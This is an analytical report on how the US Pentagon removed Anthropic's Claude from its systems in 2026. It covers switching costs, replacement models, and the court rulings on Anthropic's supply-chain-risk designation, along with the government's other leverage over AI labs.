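An agency first has to find out where it uses the model. Software companies build on each other's products, so a user may not know that an application sends requests to Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, giving them until 1 August to list their uses of Anthropic's products and another month to remove them.

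Engineers then have to rewrite prompts, the instructions a program sends to a model along with the user's question. Models respond differently to the same wording, so a prompt that works well with Claude may work badly with ChatGPT. Palantir's Maven Smart System relied on prompts and automated sequences of tasks that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites a source who expected Palantir to rebuild parts of the platform. Programs written by Claude Code keep working without it, so the rebuilding probably involved software that sends requests to Claude.

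The agency also has to test the replacement and get security approval for it. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said in a Reuters story carried by Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

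Finally, people have to learn the new model's weaknesses, and they work more slowly until they do. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the replacement makes different ones.

In a hypothetical example, an office has 100 analysts who each cost $200,000 a year. Rebuilding its software costs $250,000, testing costs $150,000, and two days of training for everyone costs about $160,000. If the analysts then get 10% less done for six months, the office loses work worth $1 million, nearly two-thirds of the total. Nobody bills the office for this lost work, so a budget can easily leave it out. The loss grows if security approval is slow and the old model is already gone. An office that can keep the old model until the new one is ready avoids much of the loss.

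### The deadline moves from August to September

On 27 February the president told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase out technology already built into military platforms, PBS reported. The longer deadline suggests that officials expected switching to be most disruptive there.

The announcement came on the eve of the war with Iran (Fortune, 2026), and the military kept using Claude in the campaign. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to go through large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days. His figure covers AI in general, so Claude's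 share is unknown. Still, at that pace, an analyst who fell behind would soon have a serious backlog.

The Pentagon was therefore fighting a war with a product that its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had called an "unacceptable supply chain risk". It could do this because the installed copies ran without Anthropic's help. If Anthropic could have ended access on the day the talks failed, the Pentagon's switching cost would have been much higher.

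Hegseth's six-month period for removing Claude would have ended on 27 August. Davies's memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical memo, without the words about unacceptable risk, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, seven weeks into the new period. Davies could grant exemptions for critical missions "where no viable alternative exists", but it is unclear how many she granted.

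Hegseth at first barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to their defence work, and courts have since disagreed about whether its actions were legal (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

Some staff delayed the replacement on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement. Contractors were considering removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

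Waiting can make sense for an individual office. Suppose moving to a new model costs 20, moving back costs another 20, and the office thinks there is an even chance of a settlement that would let it return to Claude. Moving at once has an expected cost of 30. Waiting has an expected cost of 10, plus half the extra cost of a last-minute rush, so waiting is better unless the rush would add more than 40. But such delays had a drawback for the Pentagon as a whole, because they signalled to Anthropic that its product was hard to give up.

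### Whether Claude has really gone

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move on classified systems was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. iNews24 says this was about two months later than planned because Claude was in so many systems, but 5 October is less than six weeks after 27 August.

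The two dates are consistent. If 90% of the work took 195 days, the remaining 10% would take about three weeks at the same pace, ending at the start of October.

Accounts differ on when the military stopped using Claude in Maven. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Two months later, The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven for classified operations against Iran. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". These accounts can all be right if the other services finished moving off Claude between late May and midsummer.

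Toh and Mullins were more sceptical on 26 October, writing that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement and that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. They support the second claim with links to two articles from March, which are weak evidence about October. Their doubt about the quality of the replacement is better founded, since the Pentagon's test results are not public.

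Claude has probably left Maven and most classified systems. Michael had a reason to exaggerate, but thousands of users would have known if he had been wrong about Maven. Complete removal is less certain because of the exemptions and the components hidden in contractors' software. It is also unclear whether the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has stopped using Anthropic's Mythos model.

### What users thought of the replacements

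Before the ban, an official on the Pentagon's side conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, so Claude would be hard to replace quickly. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cites sources who thought Grok was unlikely to be a like-for-like replacement.

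In March, an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. An official said that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to sort through data. Another senior official sympathised with developers frustrated at losing Claude Code but thought they should not rely on a single tool.

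The Pentagon began its own comparison at the start of March. It asked 25 heavy AI users, or "power users", in five regional commands to try models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official told Bloomberg that some had expected to prefer Anthropic but that there was less resistance than the Pentagon had feared. The official gave no scores or rankings. The testers got better results by varying the prompts from model to model. Tailoring the prompts is a fair way to find out what each model can do, but the comparison leaves out the work of rewriting prompts across thousands of existing workflows, and less experienced users may find that harder.

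By September Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he is not a neutral witness. The Pentagon also had little reason to approve new versions of Claude after February, so users may have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude.

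The complaints in March and the praise in September could both be accurate. Early on, people had to give up working tools before the substitutes were ready. By September, they had newer models and several months of practice.

### What the case shows about S

There is no public figure for the financial cost of replacing Claude. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains in a report that the military discloses little even about the types of AI it adopts or how well they work. Under a firm order from top officials, the Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from most or all of its classified systems.

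This is well below Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months. He may have been estimating the time to certify whole systems, while much of this work replaced one component inside a platform the Pentagon had already approved. Officials may also have sped up the approvals, which they would probably not do for an ordinary agency that wanted a cheaper supplier.

The case also shows that a determined buyer may drop a supplier even when replacing it is hard. Eleven days before the ban, a senior official told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" and that Anthropic would pay a price for it. So at least some of the people involved knew roughly how hard the removal would be. They seem to have cared more about being free to use AI as they chose, and perhaps about setting an example for other labs, than about keeping Claude.

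Separating S from the capability gap, G, is much harder. An analyst who gets less done with Grok may be unfamiliar with it, or Grok may be worse at the task. The difference matters in bargaining because unfamiliarity fades with use, but a capability gap lasts until the model's maker improves it. Falling complaints between March and September would fit a high S if users had mostly adjusted by then. They would fit a shrinking G equally well, since OpenAI and xAI were releasing better models over the same months.

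Claude's role may also have made it relatively easy to replace. Kahn described the version on classified networks as more like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. But the developers' complaints about losing their agents suggest deeper dependence in some places. If agents come to run whole processes and few people remember how to do the work by hand, removing their supplier will be harder than it was in 2026.

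Other companies bore some of the cost. Palantir had to rebuild software, and contractors had to search their own systems for Claude. The Pentagon could ignore those costs when it decided to drop Anthropic, unless it expected the companies to pass them on later through higher prices.

### Buying from several suppliers

The Pentagon responded mainly by signing up more suppliers. When it announced the 1 May agreements, the War Department promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier that is too costly to leave. Michael told CNBC that he wanted open-source and proprietary models, as well as infrastructure companies, for "diversity of supply".

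Not all of the eight companies the Pentagon cleared had a working substitute for Claude. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and that the Pentagon gave no prices or dates for delivering the models. The article described the companies' AI as approved for secret and top secret networks, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish whether all of them had full authorisation. By the end of August, only three of the eight (OpenAI, Google and SpaceX) had language models on the Pentagon's own portal.

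A second supplier is worth paying for if it lowers S enough. In the earlier invented example, C is 10, G is 30 and S is 20, and the lab charges 35. If the agency already runs a rival's model for part of its work, S might fall to 5 and the price to 27.5, a saving of 7.5. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance each year that the agency and the lab fall out, in which case the agency saves 15 on switching. The expected yearly benefit is 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 15, or about 8. The agency should keep the second supplier if that costs less than 8 a year.

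Another benefit, according to Kahn, is that people who can compare several models learn that the models differ and are less likely to trust any of them blindly. The drawback is that each lab gets a smaller share of the work, so it has less reason to train a special version for classified use. The Pentagon may therefore get models that are easier to replace but less suited to its work.

### Data, interfaces and fixed versions

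To prepare for a switch, an agency needs contracts that let it keep its prompts, records of past requests and graded test answers in a format that another company's software can read. With these, it can compare a new model with the old one in days. If the integrator owns them, the agency has to ask a company with its own interests for permission to use them, or recreate them.

The way applications connect to models also affects how hard it is to replace a supplier. If an agency wants each of its 20 applications to work with any of four models, direct connections would require 80 pieces of linking software. If every application and model instead used one common format, 24 would be enough, and adding a fifth model would take one more instead of 20. Wei and Shu recommend a common format for this reason, though it may leave out whatever one model does unusually well.

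The right to keep a fixed version also makes switching cheaper, because the agency can run the old model while it tests the new one. But it can make a later switch harder. After two years on the same version, an agency's tests may be out of date, and its staff may no longer know how to run them. An agency that retests its software with every update already pays part of S, so trying a rival's model costs it little extra.

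### A layer that the government owns

Wei and Shu combine these ideas as "decision sovereignty", a state's ability to keep authoritative control over a decision process that AI supports. They divide it into six elements, which the last column of the table applies to Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

| Element | What the state controls | Position with Claude in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
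| Policy | Which outputs may inform which operational actions | The Pentagon decided, within Anthropic's usage terms |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer gets each task, and what happens if one fails | Palantir's software sent requests to Claude, with no other frontier model available |
| Version | When to replace, upgrade, keep or restore a model | The Pentagon tested each version and could keep an old one |
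| Constraint | Refusals, limits on use, and when to refer a case upwards | Anthropic trained the refusals and wrote the usage terms |
| Audit | Records of what the model received and produced, and later review | Anthropic could not see prompts; how far Palantir could is unclear |
| Action | Final approval, especially for lethal force | Military staff decided, and Claude could not launch a weapon |

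To secure all six, Wei and Shu propose state-owned software that sits between users and models. It would choose a model for each request, apply the state's rules to the answer, send difficult cases to a person and record everything. It would run in a reduced mode when no suitable model is available. Commercial models would supply analysis, and an official could replace one without changing the rules around it.

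The paper is conceptual, so it provides no evidence that such a system would work in a real command or of what it would cost. It is also partly an argument for the authors' own framework, the Energetic Paradigm, whose internal methods they do not disclose. Shu belongs to an institute named after the framework. But the basic design does not depend on it, and any competent software team could try the design.

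The government probably cannot stop a bought model from refusing some requests, because a government layer can add restrictions but cannot remove the refusals that a lab has trained into the model. The layer can only send a refused request to a different model, which may refuse it too. It also needs permanent staff to maintain it, and the Pentagon has had trouble keeping the experts it already employs.

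### Dependence that remains

Having several suppliers protects an agency only against failures that affect them separately. Suppose each of two labs has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. But if both labs' models run in the same classified data centre, which has a 5% chance of a long interruption that year, the chance of having neither rises to about 6%. Adding a third lab with the same 10% risk in the same building would reduce that only to about 5%.

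Objections can spread between labs in the same way. The eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use", but a scandal over surveillance could lead staff and customers of several labs to press for the same restriction at once. The Pentagon would then find it hard to replace any of its suppliers, despite having many.

The new supplier, OpenAI, also has some of the control that worried the Pentagon. OpenAI describes its agreement as "cloud-only" and says it runs the safety software itself, including classifiers (filters that flag or block certain content) that it can update. If this is accurate, OpenAI has more control over its model in daily use than Anthropic had, even though OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon had feared hidden restrictions in Anthropic's updates, but OpenAI could change its filters without releasing a new model.

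The Pentagon's largest remaining dependence is on the integrator, Palantir. Palantir owns Maven, which already does part of what Wei and Shu want by letting one model replace another. This probably made Claude easier to remove, because people could keep the same screens and data while Palantir changed the model. On 9 March, ten days after the ban, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the memo that made Maven a formal programme. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline for the transition as 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon was thus committing itself to Palantir while trying to depend less on any one lab.

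Palantir would be much harder to replace than Anthropic was. Its software is used in all six branches of the US military and 36 federal agencies, according to Computer Weekly. Open interfaces would help only partly. An article in War on the Rocks argues that they standardize how programs exchange data but leave the supplier in control of the ontology, the definitions a platform uses to sort data into categories such as units, vehicles and threats. A new platform might receive every record from Maven and still need experts to work out what each category meant and whether its own categories matched. The article's author runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming services to national security clients, and so has an interest in how the Pentagon buys, but the same problem is common when moving any large database.

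The Pentagon has leverage over Palantir too, because Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion and few other customers could replace that business. But Palantir may keep some of the benefit when labs compete. If Palantir pays for access to the models and charges the Pentagon a fixed licence fee, a cheaper model increases its profit until the licence comes up for renewal.

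## Powers a government has that other customers lack

Any customer can stop buying from a lab, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. A government can also forbid other companies from using the lab's product in certain work, order the lab to supply it, or keep a new model off the market. In the pricing formula, these powers raise L, the other business a lab loses if talks fail. A dispute with a government can put many of Anthropic's accounts at risk at once, whereas a dispute with a bank would lose it only that bank's account.

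American courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a buyer than when it makes and enforces rules as a sovereign. The distinction matters in both lawsuits over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry made military systems vulnerable to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives agency heads a similar power over information technology more generally.

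| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not in the statute | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
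| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld (25 September) |

Both laws require the official to first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law lets the secretary restrict whom a defence contractor deals with in its other business.

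### The announced ban and the legal one

Hegseth's post of 27 February went much further than either law. He wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Rita Lin, the federal judge in California who heard the first lawsuit, wrote in her March decision (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*) that a company that ran its customer-service chatbot on Claude, for example, could no longer be a defence contractor. She also noted that the Pentagon had never applied the label to an American company.

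The legal ban was narrower than the announcement. According to a D.C. Circuit order of 8 April, the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred contractors from using the company on Pentagon work, but they could still use Claude on work for other customers. Amodei had told customers the same on 5 March. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean*, written soon after the post, had found no sign that the Pentagon had yet put the announcement into legal effect.

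The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported the wider ban. But Hegseth never rescinded it, and at a hearing in March the government refused to agree to an injunction against it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly, because it has broad freedom to choose its contractors and could stop hiring those that disobeyed.

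Even an unlawful ban can change behaviour. Suppose a contractor earns 100 a year from the Pentagon and would lose 2 by replacing Claude with another model. If it sees even a 3% chance that keeping Claude would lose it the Pentagon's business, it does better to switch. Several law firms advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns.

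The president's order added a third measure, which covered every federal agency. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. These agencies acted before Anthropic had received a formal finding that it posed a risk.

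### The California rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. It blocked the president's order, Hegseth's wider ban and the designation under the 2010 law, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay. The broadest measures had been in force for 27 days. If the customers came back, an interruption of that length would cost a lab about 7% of what a year-long ban would.

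The judge's final ruling of 27 August rests on several grounds, most importantly free speech. Under the First Amendment, the government may not punish a company for speaking on a matter of public concern. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the sanctions. The government could still win by proving that it would have imposed them anyway.

Lin inferred the government's motive from its own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in the memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in place for two years, but nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

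The government answered that it would have done the same to a company that refused the clause in silence. Lin rejected this, partly because government lawyers had said they feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. She inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions by signing. This is one of her weaker points, because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered Anthropic that option. Her evidence about timing and language is stronger.

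Lin also considered whether the government was acting as a buyer, in which case a court would give its interests more weight against the company's. Ending a contract or refusing to award one is a buyer's decision. Lin thought that a ban covering contractors' unrelated business, announced publicly as an example to others, was an exercise of sovereign power. She said Anthropic would also win under the test more favorable to the government.

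Lin held that Congress had aimed the 2010 law at covert attacks by adversaries, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The procedure was also defective. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, did the assessment instead. He completed it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Six identical letters to congressional committees left out which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

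Lin found a separate violation of due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the government takes something away. Michael assumed in the memo that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and Lin thought the company could have corrected that mistake if anyone had shown it the memo first.

Lin held that Anthropic had not proved one of its claims, that the president had no power at all to order agencies to stop using its products. A similar order might well survive a court challenge if the president gave it for a lawful reason and after a fair procedure.

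The ruling also shows a problem with using threats to bargain. Publicizing a sanction makes it a stronger warning to other suppliers, but also gives the sanctioned supplier evidence of retaliation. Lin cited Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential, as a sign that officials did not really see the company as a saboteur. She drew the same conclusion from the government's later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model. By mid-April, according to news reports she cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA had begun to deploy it.

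### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had less success in Washington, where three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, mostly financial, but gave more weight to the danger of forcing an unwanted supplier on the military during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain despite the California injunction. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

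At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, focused on how unpredictable AI models are. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, accused Hegseth of overreach (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

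Most of the disagreement was over the verbs "manipulate" and "deny." Anthropic argued that the 2018 law targets hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier must intend harm to count as a risk. The majority disagreed, using definitions that do not mention motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, quotes these definitions. To "manipulate" a product is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" a function is "to decline to grant or allow" it.

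Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so it controls the product's design. The restrictions make Claude refuse some tasks, which denies functions to users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed a particular military operation, so the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. The majority thought judges should defer to the Pentagon on this kind of security assessment.

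The majority dismissed the constitutional claims more briefly. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by giving Anthropic prompt notice of the decision and the reasons for it, then a fair chance to contest them.

The second finding is open to doubt on the facts. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received a notice on 4 March but did not see the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued. The 2018 law allows notice to come after the decision only when the need is urgent, yet the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. The Pentagon could reply that stopping new purchases was urgent, while suddenly removing Claude would have harmed operations.

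Henderson concluded from the same statute and its legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She objected that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product.

The wording partly supports each side. Two of Congress's choices in the 2018 law favour the majority. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list of harmful acts. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own records describe the threats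 it had in mind.

Henderson's point about the consequences is harder to answer. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it also runs filters on its Pentagon service that it can update on its own. If such control and refusals are enough to make a supplier a supply-chain risk, OpenAI could qualify too. A supplier's main remaining protection would be the requirement that no milder measure be available, and courts that defer heavily to the Pentagon may not enforce it strictly.

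### Whether both rulings can stand

The two courts interpreted different statutes, so both interpretations could be right. The words "subvert" and "an adversary" in one statute suggest hostility more strongly than "manipulate" and "any person" in the other.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin reviewed the president's order, Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, and the designation, while the appeals court reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. A judge could think the wider measures were retaliation and the exclusion an ordinary choice of supplier. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and both relied on Michael's memo, so it would be odd if only one was punishment for speech.

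On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or "en banc" (before the full court). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the petition, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

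The full court had not announced by 20 November whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and agreeing to rehear a case does not decide it. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work but has no court approval for the wider ban.

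### Ordering a lab to supply a model

The Defense Production Act does the opposite of a designation by compelling a company to do business with the government. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its first title lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The prison term would deter a frontier lab's executives more than the fine, which is negligible for a company of that size.

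Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he might use the Act to obtain Claude without the two disputed restrictions. He chose the designation instead, so no court has decided what the Act can require of an AI lab. The answer probably depends on what the government asks for.

The government could more easily demand an existing model without its usage terms. Anthropic was already supplying Claude Gov, so an order to keep supplying it would resemble an order for more of a factory's usual product. But the Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were regular terms. The government would answer that this exception covers matters like price and payment, and that a supplier could otherwise defeat the Defense Production Act by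 writing its objections into its standard contract.

An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be more doubtful. The same rules let a company turn down orders for things it does not supply, and a Claude without those refusals would be a new product. But the government could point out that Anthropic has already trained a special version for national security customers, which makes custom training look like a service it provides. Anthropic might then object on free-speech grounds. Amodei has described the company's training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A court might treat an order to change those values as compelled expression, or it might equally treat the model as a product with adjustable settings.

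The Act therefore looks more useful for preventing a sudden loss of supply than for changing how a model behaves. Reluctant engineers could comply slowly or leave, and outsiders would struggle to tell poor work from a hard technical problem. The Pentagon's main complaint against Anthropic was that it could not trust the next version of the company's model, and it would have had more reason to distrust a version made under threat of prosecution.

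In his post of 27 February, the president also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out, though he named no law. Amodei had already offered to help with the transition, so the threat was probably unnecessary.

### The memorandum of June 2026

After the dispute, the White House tried to build some of the Pentagon's demands into ordinary purchasing. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued on 5 June, bars suppliers from disabling AI systems that national security agencies rely on. It also provides for agencies to terminate a supplier over a "pattern of conduct" and allows waivers.

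The ban on disabling systems would have changed little for Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, because Anthropic could not reach the installed copies. The ban matters more where the lab runs the service. If OpenAI updated a filter and it then blocked a lawful military task, officials might say OpenAI had disabled part of the system, while OpenAI might call the change routine safety work. A contract would need to define the difference, or the two sides would argue about it during an operation.

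A "pattern of conduct" is a looser ground for termination than a breach of contract. An agency could cite together several acts that the contract permits, such as a slow update, an awkward question about an operation and a critical interview. This helps an agency whose supplier obstructs it without breaching the contract. But if officials counted public criticism as part of the pattern, the supplier could make the free-speech argument that succeeded in California.

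The waivers make the policy more workable but weaken the government's bargaining position, because a lab with a much better model has a reason to hold out for a waiver. The White House had already made such an exception in practice when it let the NSA use Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation.

Other parts of the memorandum would reduce the government's dependence without punishing anyone. They call for agencies to use multiple suppliers, and for more secure computing and better access to experts. These measures take longer than a sanction and cost money, but courts have little reason to block them. They also give the government better alternatives if it can't reach an agreement with any particular lab. However, a presidential memorandum binds agencies and affects companies only through their contracts with those agencies. It provides no money by itself, and a later president can revoke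 it.

### Control over release

The government can also affect whether a lab may sell a model to anyone. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

Export-control law lets the government require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. A lab with millions of users may not be able to tell which are foreign citizens, so a restriction on foreign users can force it to withdraw a model from Americans too.

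The power to make a lab withdraw models gives the government far more leverage than its own purchases do. Suppose a lab earns $50 million a day from the models it has to withdraw. If no customers switched to an older model, a 19-day withdrawal would cost the lab $950 million, nearly five times the ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. The actual loss would be smaller, because some customers would switch.

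Courts offer less protection against export-control decisions than they did against the designation. Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets a company challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. Several of Anthropic's successful claims in California relied on that Act. A lab could still bring a constitutional claim, but it would need evidence of something like retaliation. An official who gave a plausible security reason in private would leave much less evidence than Hegseth did.

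The withdrawal may have had nothing to do with bargaining. Models that can find and exploit software flaws are dangerous if misused, and a government might want time to assess them regardless of who made them. No public evidence shows that the June directive was a reprisal for the Pentagon dispute. But whatever the reason, a lab that has seen the government use this power once has to allow for it in later negotiations.

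An executive order in the same month took a gentler approach, calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A lab may find it hard to refuse such a request when it knows the Commerce Department can issue an order.

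Early access to a model strengthens the government's position in two ways. Officials learn what the model can do before they discuss buying it, which makes it harder for the lab to exaggerate. They can also delay the release, and even a month matters when a lab's lead may last less than a year. How much power this gives them depends on the rules for ending a review, which outsiders cannot check. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration was still withholding details of the framework.

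### Whether coercion drives suppliers away

Critics of the designation argue that it will make companies reluctant to work with the military. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. After the April order, an industry representative warned of "substantial business uncertainty" (Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*). These groups represent companies that would benefit from tighter limits on the Pentagon, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest.

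A lab that knows what happened to Anthropic will count the risk of a sanction as part of the cost of taking a contract. In the earlier example, serving an agency costs 10 and the agreed price is 35. Suppose the lab sees a 10% chance each year that a dispute will lead to a sanction costing it 400 in other business. Its expected cost rises by 40, so the lowest price it would accept is 50. The agency would still pay up to 60, so the two would settle at 55, and the agency would pay 20 more for the same model because of the lab's fear of a sanction. If the chance were 15%, the lab would need at least 70, which is more than the agency would pay, and there would be no deal.

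A company that refuses to sell to the government may avoid a designation that arises from a contract dispute, but export controls apply to every lab, and the Defense Production Act can reach a company that never wanted the government as a customer. Where refusing to sell is as dangerous as selling, fear of these powers pushes a company towards signing a contract.

So far the largest companies have continued to do business with the government. Google signed its classified agreement two months after the ban, and days later the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies. These deals are good evidence that suppliers did not immediately boycott the government, but they don't show whether the companies signed willingly, charged more or declined to build anything specifically for military use. Some small firms may also have decided not to bid, which would leave no public record.

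Any lasting damage is more likely to come from suppliers investing less in products for the Pentagon. The Pentagon worked with Anthropic under the two restrictions for a long time, then demanded their removal after the company had paid for security approvals and a special model. Later suppliers may ask for more money upfront, or offer their ordinary commercial product and leave the Pentagon to adapt it.

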